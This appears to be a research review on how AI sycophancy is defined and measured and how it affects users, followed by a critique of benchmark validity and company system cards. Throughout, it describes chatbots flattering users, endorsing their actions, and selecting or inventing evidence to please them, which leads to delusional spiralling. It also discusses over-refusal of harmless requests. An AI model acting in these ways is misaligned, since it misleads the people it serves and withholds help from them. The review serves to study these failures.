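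The formula leaves out responses that affirm the user only implicitly or take no position. A model that endorses the user on 20 of 100 questions, disagrees on 10 and takes no position on 70 therefore has an endorsement rate of 67%. For the median model, the rate on general advice was based on 885 of the 3,027 questions. Cheng and colleagues report that other ways of counting give the same overall pattern. On the Reddit posts, the models had to answer with only a verdict, so the 51% does not describe the advice they would give in a normal conversation.

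The human baseline is also open to question. Simanaitis Says (2026), a personal blog, quotes a critic named Meng who doubts that highly rated online comments reflect real social interaction and adds that people are probably sycophantic too. A friend might well spare a poster's feelings, but a stranger on Reddit has little reason to. The models may therefore flatter users more than strangers on a forum do, but not much more than the people users would otherwise have asked.

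### What people perceive

Rehani and colleagues instead had people rate chatbots. In three studies with 877 participants in total, each person read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot's behaviour. The researchers began with 30 items from dictionary definitions and earlier research and ended with eight, grouped into three facets. "Uncritical Agreement" covers whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, disagreed, or questioned assumptions (the last two reverse-scored). "Obsequiousness" covers excessive flattery, eagerness to please and trying to get into the user's good graces. "Excitement" covers enthusiasm about the conversation and excitement about engaging with the user.

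The agreement items do not measure whether the agreement was warranted, so a chatbot would get the same score for supporting a user who is plainly wrong as for supporting one who is plainly right. The scale also omits insincerity, which several of the dictionary definitions emphasize, because the items about authenticity caused statistical problems in the first study. Dropping those items may be a sensible way to get a working scale, but it changes what the scale measures.

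The three-factor model's fit in the third study was tolerable. Its CFI was .94 and its RMSEA was .11, and these improved to .97 and .08 when the researchers allowed two similarly worded agreement items to share extra variance, a change they made after seeing the data.

Rehani and colleagues say they assessed discriminant validity by comparing a chatbot instructed to agree and flatter with one instructed to challenge the user. In the second study, the agreeable chatbot scored far higher overall (d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, was 2.32) and somewhat higher on Excitement (d = .46). This comparison is known-groups evidence, not discriminant validity, because a questionnaire about how pleasant the chatbot was might give the same result.

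Better evidence comes from correlations with other ratings, which the researchers also publish. The table gives the results for the second and third studies.

| Facet | Correlations with the other two facets | Correlation with perceived empathy | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical Agreement | .26 to .61 | .34 and .34 | −.01 and .02 |
| Obsequiousness | .32 to .61 | .09 and −.06 | −.26 and −.34 |
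| Excitement | .26 to .37 | .45 and .45 | .24 and .25 |

Obsequiousness is almost unrelated to perceived empathy and goes with lower trust, so people were not simply giving high ratings to chatbots they liked. Excitement is harder to distinguish from empathy, because it correlates more strongly with empathy (.45) than with either of the other facets of sycophancy (.26 to .37). Measurement error does not explain this. The published factor loadings imply a reliability of about .68 for Excitement in the third study. If the empathy questionnaire has a reliability of .90, Excitement's corrected correlation is about .58 with empathy, compared with .42 to .50 with the other two facets. Rehani and colleagues suggest that the warmth people want from AI may be what makes it sycophantic. A simpler explanation is that the two Excitement items measure warmth or friendliness and do not belong in the scale.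 Rehani and colleagues themselves suspect that Excitement is the facet least necessary to sycophancy.

The evidence that the facets share an underlying construct is also weaker than the published correlations suggest. Agreement and Obsequiousness correlated .61 in the second study, but that figure pools ratings of two very different chatbots, one of which was instructed both to agree and to flatter. The published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of about .22 among people who rated the same type of chatbot, assuming the groups were equal in size. The same calculation reduces the third study's correlation from .49 to about .27. Much of the correlation between the facets may therefore come from the researchers' instructions. Chatbots that agree without flattering, or flatter without agreeing, would provide a better test.

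Rehani and colleagues also had three language models apply the scale to 838 conversations. The models distinguished the two chatbots much more sharply than people did, especially on Excitement, where d rose from about .5 to between 3.6 and 3.7. This is only partly because people's ratings vary more, since human raters put the two chatbots about 0.4 points apart on a five-point scale and the models put them 1.9 to 2.2 points apart. There may have been a halo effect, in which the models identified a chatbot as sycophantic and then rated it high on everything. Rehani and colleagues conclude that automated raters can do what human raters do, but the two gave very different results on Excitement.

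Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, propose treating sycophancy as a matter of degree, with five levels: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic. Two samples of 501 and 502 people read about conflicts at work or in private life and used a six-item scale of perceived sycophancy to rate AI replies written to match each level. Ratings rose with the level, as intended, and the scale's alpha was .94.

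Trust and perceived competence, by contrast, were highest for neutral or affirmative replies and fell once the reply became sycophantic. This is evidence that perceived sycophancy is not just the opposite of trust, since critical and flattering replies can both lower trust. Yu and Rau also planned to check whether sycophancy was a distinct perception by correlating it with trust, competence and warmth, but the main text of their paper does not report these correlations.

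The levels depend on how strongly the AI sides with the user, not on whether the user is right. If an employee complains that a manager is stealing wages and the chatbot strongly agrees, the reply would count as sycophantic even if the complaint is justified. One item, on whether the AI would have agreed even if the user had clearly been in the wrong, comes closer to the usual meaning of sycophancy, but a person who reads one reply can only guess the answer. Researchers could check directly by giving the chatbot each side's account of the same quarrel and seeing whether it tells both people they are right.

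### What changes in the user's beliefs

Cheng and colleagues tested the effects on users in two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from Reddit and read an AI response that told them they were in the right or in the wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

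In the live experiment, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The differences were larger in the imagined disputes, at 2.04 and 1.45 points.

Because the researchers assigned people to chatbots at random, the chatbots almost certainly caused these differences. The sycophantic chatbot may have made people more self-righteous, or the critical one may have made them doubt themselves. We can't tell which from these experiments, because neither included a neutral chatbot and participants did not rate beforehand how right they were.

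Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments on political attitudes with 3,285 people. In the first, as Hedrih (2026) describes, participants discussed gun control with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or one with no special instructions, while a control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. Everyone rated their position on gun control, and how certain they were of it, before and after the conversation.

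Compared with the control group, the sycophantic chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme, and the disagreeable one made them 2.28 points less extreme. Comparing only those two chatbots would have shown a gap of 4.96 points, 46% of it from the disagreement. Some of the 1.04 points in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment probably also came from disagreement, though nobody can say how much.

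*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included the missing comparison with a neutral chatbot. Three groups discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot for three weeks, and a fourth group had no chatbot (1,364 people in all). The researchers made the neutral chatbot by having a language model edit validating language out of its replies. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those with the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or make them worse at seeing the other side, than one with a neutral chatbot did.

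These results don't contradict those of Cheng and colleagues, who asked people how right they themselves were, rather than how much they blamed someone else. But the results suggest that validation changes beliefs less than comparisons with a hostile chatbot imply.

### Whether it promotes dependence

Cheng and colleagues' title also claims that sycophantic AI "promotes dependence", but neither experiment included a dependence scale. The claim rests mainly on a single item, in which participants rated how likely they were to use the chatbot for similar questions in future. These ratings were 13% higher in the sycophantic condition in both experiments. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot 6% to 9% more and rated its responses as 9% better.

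These are signs of satisfaction. Someone who plans to return to a good restaurant isn't dependent on it, and the question does not measure loss of control, distress or an inability to manage alone. "Promotes willingness to return" would be a more accurate title. Repeated praise might eventually lead to emotional dependence, as *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues, but one conversation is not enough to show that.

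Ibrahim and colleagues' trial provides somewhat closer evidence. People usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group (d = .19). The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), but spent no less time with other people. These small changes could be an early stage of dependence or could go no further.

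### Delusional spiralling in an ideal reasoner

Small average effects may hide rare but severe ones. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) opens with the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness. After weeks of talking to a chatbot, he believed he was trapped in a false universe and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in which people became highly confident of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots.

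Chandra and colleagues use a mathematical model to ask whether sycophancy could cause this even in someone who reasons perfectly. A claim is either true or false, and the user starts out 50% confident in it. Each of 100 rounds has the same steps:

1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70% confident that the claim is false, she has a 70% chance of stating that it is false.
2. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
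3. An impartial reply reports one piece at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, and invents it if necessary.
4. The user updates her confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report multiplies the odds the user gives one side by 1.5 (.60/.40). A "catastrophic" spiral means reaching 99% confidence in the false answer, or odds of 99 to 1. This requires 12 more misleading reports than accurate ones, because 1.5¹² is about 130 and 1.5¹¹ is about 86. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of this ever happening is (.40/.60)¹², or about 0.8%. With a chatbot that is always sycophantic, it is about 50%, because the reports contain no information about the truth and only amplify whichever opinion gets ahead.

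Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence reduces the problem but does not remove it. When the user states the false view, at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it 64% of the time (1 − .60²), and the chatbot can truthfully report that piece. When she states the true view, she gets a misleading report only if both pieces are misleading, which happens 16% of the time (.40²). If the chatbot always selects evidence this way, misleading reports become more common than accurate ones once her confidence in the false answer passes about 71%. After that, her beliefs tend to move further from the truth even though the chatbot reports only real evidence.

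Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invents evidence at random instead of to please the user. Among users who trusted the chatbot, it caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic one at every rate of invention, so in the model agreement adds to the harm of false information. Warning users that the chatbot may be sycophantic made spirals much rarer. Spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, but at higher rates users could usually tell that the chatbot was sycophantic.

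The user in the main simulation calculates ideally but wrongly believes that the chatbot is impartial. Someone who starts at 50% and is right about how a source selects its evidence can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood at most about 1% of the time (1/99). The warned user is right about this on average across the rates of sycophancy she considers possible, so she seldom spirals. The high rates of spiraling therefore depend on both sycophancy and misplaced trust.

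Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist spiraling. This is doubtful, since a stubborn person who ignores the chatbot will never spiral. The user in the model also has no friends, doctors or books to consult. Chandra and colleagues cite rates of 50% to 70% from SycEval to show that realistic chatbots are sycophantic enough to matter. But SycEval's rates include cases where a chatbot accepts a valid correction, whereas the rate in the model is the share of replies in which a chatbot selects or invents evidence to please the user. Treating the two as the same because both are called the rate of sycophancy is an example of the jingle fallacy.

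The model shows that sycophancy could produce delusions in this way, not that it did so for Torres. Researchers could test the model safely with trivial claims by randomly assigning people to argue for or against a claim at the start of a long conversation with a sycophantic chatbot. The model predicts that people's beliefs should move towards the side they started on.

### Persuasion, reassurance and justified updating

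When a conversation with a chatbot changes what someone believes, the cause may be the chatbot's arguments rather than its sycophancy. A chatbot that agrees with a supporter of gun control will usually also give reasons for gun control, and good reasons can persuade people no matter who offers them.

Rathje and colleagues tested this in their third experiment by varying whether the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots provided facts. Iyer reports that with facts, the sycophantic chatbot left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable one, and that without facts there was no difference. The researchers conclude that one-sided facts change attitudes and validation makes the conversation more enjoyable. This suggests that flattery itself had little effect on political beliefs, and that the chatbot changed minds much as a partisan newspaper does. *AI-Supported Information Seeking*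 (2026) likewise treats biased information and sycophancy as separate influences in an experiment on ranked-choice voting.

But the choice of facts can itself be sycophantic. A partisan newspaper prints the same story for everyone, whereas a sycophantic chatbot gives supporters of gun control one set of facts and opponents another. To separate the effect of sycophancy from that of one-sided arguments, researchers could add a chatbot that argues for gun control with everyone. If supporters' beliefs change as much after talking to it as after talking to the sycophantic one, the arguments explain the effect on an individual. Sycophancy would still matter for society, because it would push the two sides apart.

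Sycophancy may also be hard to separate from warmth, but experimental evidence suggests that they differ. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published their work in *Science* with three experiments and 2,405 participants. The news site PsyPost reports that a warmer, more informal tone did not change the effect on people's judgement, which depended on whether the advice endorsed their actions. Because the experiment varied tone and endorsement separately, this is better evidence that sycophancy differs from empathy than anything in the Social Sycophancy Scale. Whether participants were told that the advice came from a human or an AI also made no difference to their judgement. The harm, if it is one, is therefore not specific to chatbots, although a chatbot can flatter far more people than a friend can.

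Reassurance changes how people feel but may not change their beliefs. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people felt better and more understood after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the neutral one, but they did not become significantly more certain of their views. Asking participants only whether the conversation had "helped" could not have distinguished these effects.

People can also become more certain of a view without the view becoming more extreme. For example, someone who mildly supports gun control may lose their doubts about it without supporting it more strongly. Rathje and colleagues measured both and found that certainty rose by 4.04 percentage points and extremity by 2.68. "Belief change" covers both results, but they may have different consequences, since a person who is certain of a moderate view may be harder to correct than one who holds an extreme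 view tentatively.

Sycophancy-driven belief change is hardest to separate from justified updating. A person who is right should become more confident on hearing good evidence, so researchers can identify a rise in confidence as distortion only if they know the right answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) therefore used a task in which participants had to discover a hidden rule. Among the 105 who worked with an ordinary GPT model, confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first round and the third. This rise should be compared with the change in a group who saw random examples that fitted the true rule, including some that contradicted their guesses. Those examples could show people that they were wrong, whereas examples chosen to fit a guess could make people more confident in it even if it was false.

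An invented example shows why average confidence can mislead. Suppose that 100 people are each 60% confident of an answer, and half of them are right. After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, all of them are 80% confident. An informative chatbot has the same effect on the 50 people who were right, but lowers the others' confidence in their original answer to 40%. One measure of error is the squared gap between a person's confidence and the truth (1 if their answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), averaged over everyone. This error starts at .26, rises to .34 with the sycophantic chatbot and falls to .10 with the informative one.

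No single control condition deals with all of these alternatives.

| Alternative explanation | Comparison needed | Result that would point to sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Being challenged lowers confidence | A neutral chatbot and an unrelated conversation | The sycophantic chatbot changes beliefs relative to both |
| Ordinary persuasion | A chatbot that gives everyone the same arguments | Beliefs change more when the chatbot adapts its arguments to the user |
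| Warmth or reassurance | A warm chatbot that takes no side, with separate ratings of mood and belief | Beliefs change only when the chatbot agrees |
| Greater confidence only | Ratings of position and certainty before and after | Position changes as well as certainty |
| Justified updating | Questions with known answers, on which half the users start out wrong | Confidence rises as much in wrong answers as in right ones |

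The fourth comparison only establishes what kind of change took place, since sycophancy could also raise people's confidence without changing what they believe. Rathje and colleagues come closest to covering the first four comparisons, but they studied political opinions, which can't be marked right or wrong. Answers in the rule-discovery task can be, but few people care about a hidden rule as much as they care about a family quarrel.

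### When the change is a harm

Whether a belief is true doesn't determine whether it is harmful. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) defines affective harm as an effect on someone's emotions that damages their wellbeing, autonomy or ability to act as themselves, whether or not they recognize it. The last clause matters for sycophancy because people who enjoy flattery are unlikely to report it as a problem. Rathje and colleagues found that people viewed the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased. If the user's own opinion doesn't settle whether a change is harmful, researchers need another standard, which they should state before collecting the data.

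Cheng and colleagues' standard is willingness to repair a relationship, which they measured with three statements: that the person should apologize, should do something to make things better, and should change certain aspects of themselves. In the imagined disputes, the Reddit verdict gave some reason to think the person was at fault, but in the live experiment the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts and heard only one side. Someone whose partner bullies them and who stops believing they must apologize would count as less "prosocial", although the change may be good for them.

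To test whether sycophantic advice causes harm, researchers could collect accounts from both people in a conflict, have independent judges decide who was at fault, and contact both people a month later. If sycophantic advice left more relationships broken where the user had been at fault, it would be reasonable to call the effect a harm. This method would also measure harm to the other person, who never used the chatbot.

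### From a benchmark score to an effect on users

A sycophancy score would be most useful if models with higher scores changed people's beliefs more. None of the experiments described here compared several models' benchmark scores with the size of their effects on users.

Cheng and colleagues checked that their sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do. This makes the experiment more realistic, but it does not show that a model that endorsed users' actions half as often would have a smaller effect.

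Rathje and colleagues expected GPT-4o without special instructions to make attitudes more extreme, but found no significant effect. Yet GPT-4o was also one of the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues describe as highly sycophantic. Both findings can be true, since a model may flatter people about their personal conflicts and still be balanced about gun control. But a single sycophancy score for GPT-4o would have predicted at least one of these findings poorly.

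A direct test would randomly assign people to, say, ten unmodified models and measure how far each model changed their beliefs compared with a neutral chatbot. Researchers would then correlate these effects with the models' benchmark scores. With only ten models, the correlation would have to exceed about .63 to be statistically significant, so the study would need many models as well as many people. Researchers should also repeat the test on different topics, because a benchmark that predicts effects on personal quarrels may not predict effects on politics or health.

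## Validation steps that AI safety evaluations leave out

A sycophancy benchmark could fail to predict which models change people's beliefs most because of a mistake at any of several earlier steps. Its makers might have defined sycophancy too loosely, covered only part of it, or used a grader that rewards a polite tone. Three audits of AI benchmarks indicate how often researchers check for such problems. The system cards that companies publish with new models give some idea of how those companies score harms to users.

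### What benchmark papers report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Keyword and automated screening narrowed down 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 specialists read those that remained.

Most of the papers (78.2%) define what their benchmark measures, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. So about 41% of all the benchmarks have a widely accepted definition. Contested definitions are common in tests of alignment (how closely a model's behavior matches what people want), which cover qualities such as "harmlessness".

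Just over half of the papers (53.4%) present evidence that their benchmark measures what it is meant to. This count is generous because it includes papers whose authors only suggest that their design captures users' intentions better. About a third (35.2%) compare their benchmark with others for similar phenomena. Convergent evidence requires at least such a comparison, though the comparison may be only a paragraph on how two datasets differ.

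Only 16.0% report uncertainty or use statistical tests when they compare models. Suppose one chatbot avoids flattery in 80% of 200 test conversations and another in 84% of a different 200. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3.5 to 11.5 percentage points, so the second chatbot may be no better. These checks address precision, not validity, but without them readers can't tell whether there is a difference to interpret.

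The exact percentages are uncertain because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their average agreement, corrected for chance, was only .524. But disagreement between reviewers is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 78% to 16%.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and applied a stricter standard to definitions than Bean and colleagues, who covered benchmarks of every kind. Only 79 (38%) base their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Without such a basis, a team can define "emotional reliance" clearly but has only its own judgement for deciding where healthy use ends.

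In 143 of the benchmarks (68%), the model receives a single message and gives a single reply. This format is poorly suited to testing for attachment or delusional beliefs, which can develop over weeks, though it may be enough to test whether a model will explain how to build a weapon. A chatbot might respond sensibly to "you're the only one who understands me" as an opening message but badly to the same message after 200 friendly ones.

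Yu and colleagues also found that 166 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on binary outcomes, such as pass or fail. Under binary scoring, a reply that overpraises a poem would count as just as sycophantic as one that encourages someone to stop taking their medication. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

Researchers can instead use graded scales. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) scored 8,830 responses from three generations of Google's Gemini models on separate five-point scales for sycophancy, truthfulness and how specific the refusals were, and checked the scales against human ratings. Separate scales also let researchers examine whether sycophancy and untruthfulness differ in practice, since a model may accept a false claim because of sycophancy or because it lacks the correct information.

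Yu and colleagues describe safety scores as proxies of proxies. Researchers turn a construct into a set of prompts, then turn the replies into a number, and they can lose part of the construct at each step. Halving a toxicity score, for example, does not necessarily halve the harm to users. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues coded by hand, only 72 (34%) specify which risks they leave out. They regard their counts as indications of a trend, not precise measurements.

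### Whether benchmarks with the same name agree

A benchmark can have a clear definition and a plausible justification and still measure something other than what it is meant to. Checking this requires results from many models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 on capabilities and 39 on safety.

They first noted what each benchmark's own paper said it measured, then grouped benchmarks with similar aims under one label, such as "refusal" or "bias". They removed four benchmarks that hardly distinguished the models and four whose results depended heavily on the format of the answers. For the remaining 48, they compared how each pair ranked the models, using Spearman's correlation:

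ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose one sycophancy benchmark ranks five models in the order A, B, C, D, E. If another ranks them B, A, D, C, E, the correlation is .80. If it ranks them C, D, A, E, B, the correlation is −.10, and a buyer looking for the least sycophantic model would choose a different one depending on the benchmark.

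Desai and colleagues then applied a version of Campbell and Fiske's reasoning. Two bias benchmarks should agree closely with each other, and more closely than either agrees with a privacy benchmark.

Safety benchmarks often failed the first part of this test. Within the groups for refusal, bias and safety detection (recognizing unsafe content), many correlations between benchmarks were near zero or negative. Capability benchmarks correlated much more strongly within each group but tended to fail the second part. Reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with one another, so the two labels may describe a single ability. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others in their own group.

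Rankings can hide differences between individual questions, so Desai and colleagues also used a model from educational testing:

P(model passes a question) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted results they had set aside, first giving each AI model one ability score and then giving it a separate score for each benchmark. Their measure of accuracy runs from .5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. Separate scores improved accuracy by .012 on average when both benchmarks concerned the same capability, and by .032 when both concerned the same safety concept. Both gains are small, but the larger gain for safety is consistent with the weak agreement in the rankings.

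The largest gain (.062) was for pairs of a refusal benchmark and an over-refusal benchmark, which tests whether a model turns down harmless requests. Models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. Desai and colleagues treat this as evidence that the two concepts are distinct, since researchers created over-refusal benchmarks to detect a failure that refusal benchmarks miss.

A strong inverse correlation could also mean that both benchmarks measure one tendency to refuse, scored in opposite directions. The question-level analysis doesn't rule this out, because a single ability score cannot represent an inverse relationship, and Desai and colleagues mention reversing the scores only for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The two benchmarks are still worth using together, because refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones are both failures.

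### Shared methods and language-model judges

Scores can also agree because they come from the same method. BBQ and DecodingTrust both test for gender bias and racial bias. If gender bias is a general property of a model, the model's gender scores on the two benchmarks should agree. Desai and colleagues found that scores for different groups on the same benchmark agreed more closely than scores for the same group on different benchmarks.

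They then tested whether two benchmarks were more alike when they shared a concept and when they shared a scoring format, using a regression on all pairs of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. With three formats (multiple choice, written answers matched to a key, and written answers graded by a language model), the coefficient was .275 for a shared format and .138 for a shared concept. With only two formats (graded by a language model or not), it was .526 for a shared format and −.058 for a shared concept.

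In the second version, whether two benchmarks both use a judge helps predict how similar their results are, but whether they test the same concept does not. One explanation is that judges favour certain kinds of answer, whatever the question. But the .526 figure may exaggerate this effect. The second version counts a multiple-choice reasoning test and a comprehension test with an answer key as sharing a method, and those two would probably agree anyway because both depend on general ability. The first version gives a more cautious estimate, and format still matters more than concept in that version.

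Researchers could measure the effect of using a language model as the judge by having people grade the same answers. If two benchmarks agreed closely when the model graded both but not when people did, the agreement would come from the judge.

This matters for harms to users because companies often use language models as graders. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, language models grade the tests of both emotional reliance and mental health. If both scores improve after an update, the chatbot may handle both problems better, or it may have adopted a tone that graders score highly. In Rehani and colleagues' study, automated raters scored two chatbots much further apart on excitement than people did, which gives some reason for concern.

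Many papers do not report how well graders agree. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban chose the papers to illustrate known kinds of failure, so the share across the field may be lower.

Caban also proposes that scores used to decide whether to release a model should have a Krippendorff's alpha of at least .80. The ImpactBench judge and OpenAI's clinicians would probably both fall short, and even an alpha of .80 would show only that the scores are reliable, not that they are valid.

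### A bias test that may measure reasoning

Desai and colleagues also tested whether particular benchmarks are mislabeled. Their clearest case is BBQ, which asks questions about short descriptions of people. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it has learned a stereotype, or because it reasons badly and tends to choose someone regardless.

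To compare the two explanations, they calculated how strongly BBQ accuracy correlated with reasoning benchmarks and with other bias benchmarks, ignoring the sign of the correlations. The average correlation with reasoning was higher by .15 (95% confidence interval .07 to .23). DecodingTrust's fairness test, which asks a model to predict people's incomes, also correlated more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with bias benchmarks. OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, passed this check because it correlated much more strongly with other over-refusal benchmarks than with any of the capabilities they tried.

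Two hypothetical models each answer 80 of 100 questions like the one about the gym correctly. The first gives the stereotyped answer in all 20 of its errors, and the second does so in only 10. Their accuracy is identical, though only the first shows a clear bias. BBQ has a separate bias score, but companies more often report accuracy, often as the only bias result they publish with a new model. A company could therefore report progress on bias when its model had only become better at reading.

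Tests of sycophancy could have the same problem. A model with little medical knowledge may give way when a user disputes its answer, because it has no good grounds for defending it. If scores on such a test correlated more strongly with medical knowledge than with other measures of sycophancy, "sycophancy" would be a doubtful name for them. Desai and colleagues have published their data, so the makers of a new benchmark could check for this fairly easily by running it on some of the same models.

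### Concepts with several parts

Desai and colleagues do not conclude that safety benchmarks are badly made, because safety concepts may have several dimensions and what counts as safe can depend on the task, the user and the setting. A model could do well on a bias benchmark that tests hiring decisions and badly on one that tests offensive jokes without either benchmark being flawed. They compare such cases to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. The score is a formative measure because it combines five signs that need not correlate.

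This is a reasonable defence, but it limits what researchers can claim from a single score. If bias has several independent parts, a result on one of them should have a narrower name, such as "stereotyped hiring decisions". Weak correlations are compatible with sound measurement only if the researchers stop claiming that their benchmarks measure one general attribute.

Benchmarks can also agree without sharing any safety concept, because a model with greater general ability may do better on many of them at once. Desai and colleagues suggest statistically removing the main factor common to all the benchmarks and repeating the comparison, but they did not do this.

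The study left out multi-turn tests, tests that need human graders and tests without public data. Its seven safety concepts are refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour. They do not include sycophancy, overreliance or dependence, and no users took part in the study. The study shows how convergent and discriminant validity tests can work for AI models, but it remains unknown whether scores for harms to users would pass them.

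### How companies score harms to users

Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their review may miss benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. These benchmarks often matter most because companies consult them when deciding whether to release a model.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra mainly reports the "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's replies and actions stay within OpenAI's policies. A chatbot that told every lonely user "I can't discuss that" would score very well on this measure alone. The card also reports how often the model refuses legitimate requests, which should reveal such evasion.

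The test cases come from difficult real conversations, chosen because existing models did not respond well to them. Such cases are useful for finding faults, but they can make a newer model look better than it is. Suppose two models each respond badly to 10% of conversations, and their failures are unrelated. On a test containing only the first model's failures, the first model fails every time and the second fails 10% of the time, although neither is safer in general. The effect is smaller if the cases are failures of other, older models. OpenAI gives a similar explanation for earlier models' low scores on its test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

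Scores with the same name may also measure different things. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test cases change, so readers should generally not compare scores from different system cards. It runs its main tests on the model without the surrounding safeguards, but tested replies to users under 18 with that age group's protections in place. A higher score for these users than for adults could therefore reflect the safeguards, the different rules or the model itself.

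OpenAI's table of contents shows that the card's first nine sections include conversations with simulated users about mental health, but no heading there names sycophancy. The card may still cover some of what other researchers call sycophancy under another name, such as emotional reliance or deception. OpenAI's October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), also lists simulated users, along with a test called MentalHealthBench.

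Another validity question is whether simulated users behave like real ones. Caban describes work by Seshadri and colleagues, who compared simulated customers with real people in four countries on online shopping tasks. The AI agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulated customers were also more polite than real ones and asked more questions. Results with simulated customers matched those with real people less well for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. If simulated users in distress are also unusually polite and clear, a chatbot could pass the test and still miss the distress of a teenager who types "whatever, it's fine".

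Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model was markedly less sycophantic than the previous Sonnet model but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Reporting both is good practice because a model could avoid flattery by discouraging everyone.

But the two results don't show whether the model became more discerning or just harsher. Suppose an older model praises 90% of good business plans and 60% of bad ones. A newer model that praises 90% of the good plans and 30% of the bad ones is better at telling them apart. One that praises 60% and 30% flatters people less often but is no better at telling good plans from bad, since the gap between the two rates is still 30 points. To distinguish these outcomes, the test needs plans whose quality independent judges have already rated.

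Anthropic's cards also include a "user wellbeing" category. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as its predecessor in this and several other areas. In September, it included user wellbeing in the standard safety evaluations for Claude Mythos 5.1, which covered both single messages and longer conversations and had mixed results overall. Testing longer conversations is an improvement on most safety benchmarks, but despite the category's name, the scores measure the model's responses rather than users' wellbeing.

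Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for its evaluation approach. Using the same method makes the two models easier to compare, but evidence that a score was valid for the older model may not hold for the newer one.

Companies also release new models faster than most studies of users can finish. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash dated between 21 July and 2 September 2026. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. With recruitment and analysis added, a four-week trial like the MIT Media Lab's could easily finish after the company had replaced the model being studied.

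### Experts, outside testers and estimates of exposure

Companies have consulted people who know the problems first-hand. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the October 2025 update to GPT-5, and says the update reduced undesirable responses by 65% to 80%. Such experts can point out that a definition is incomplete or that a reply that seems kind would be harmful. Their approval is evidence that a test has the right content, but they may be wrong about how users will react over several months.

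Outside testers can provide a partial check on a company's scores. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra outperformed its predecessor in all six categories for users under 18, including emotional reliance. A month later, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk because it had failed in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Both findings can be true, since a model can improve and still fall short of an outside group's standard. To provide convergent evidence, both organizations would need to test the same set of models so that others could see whether their rankings agree.

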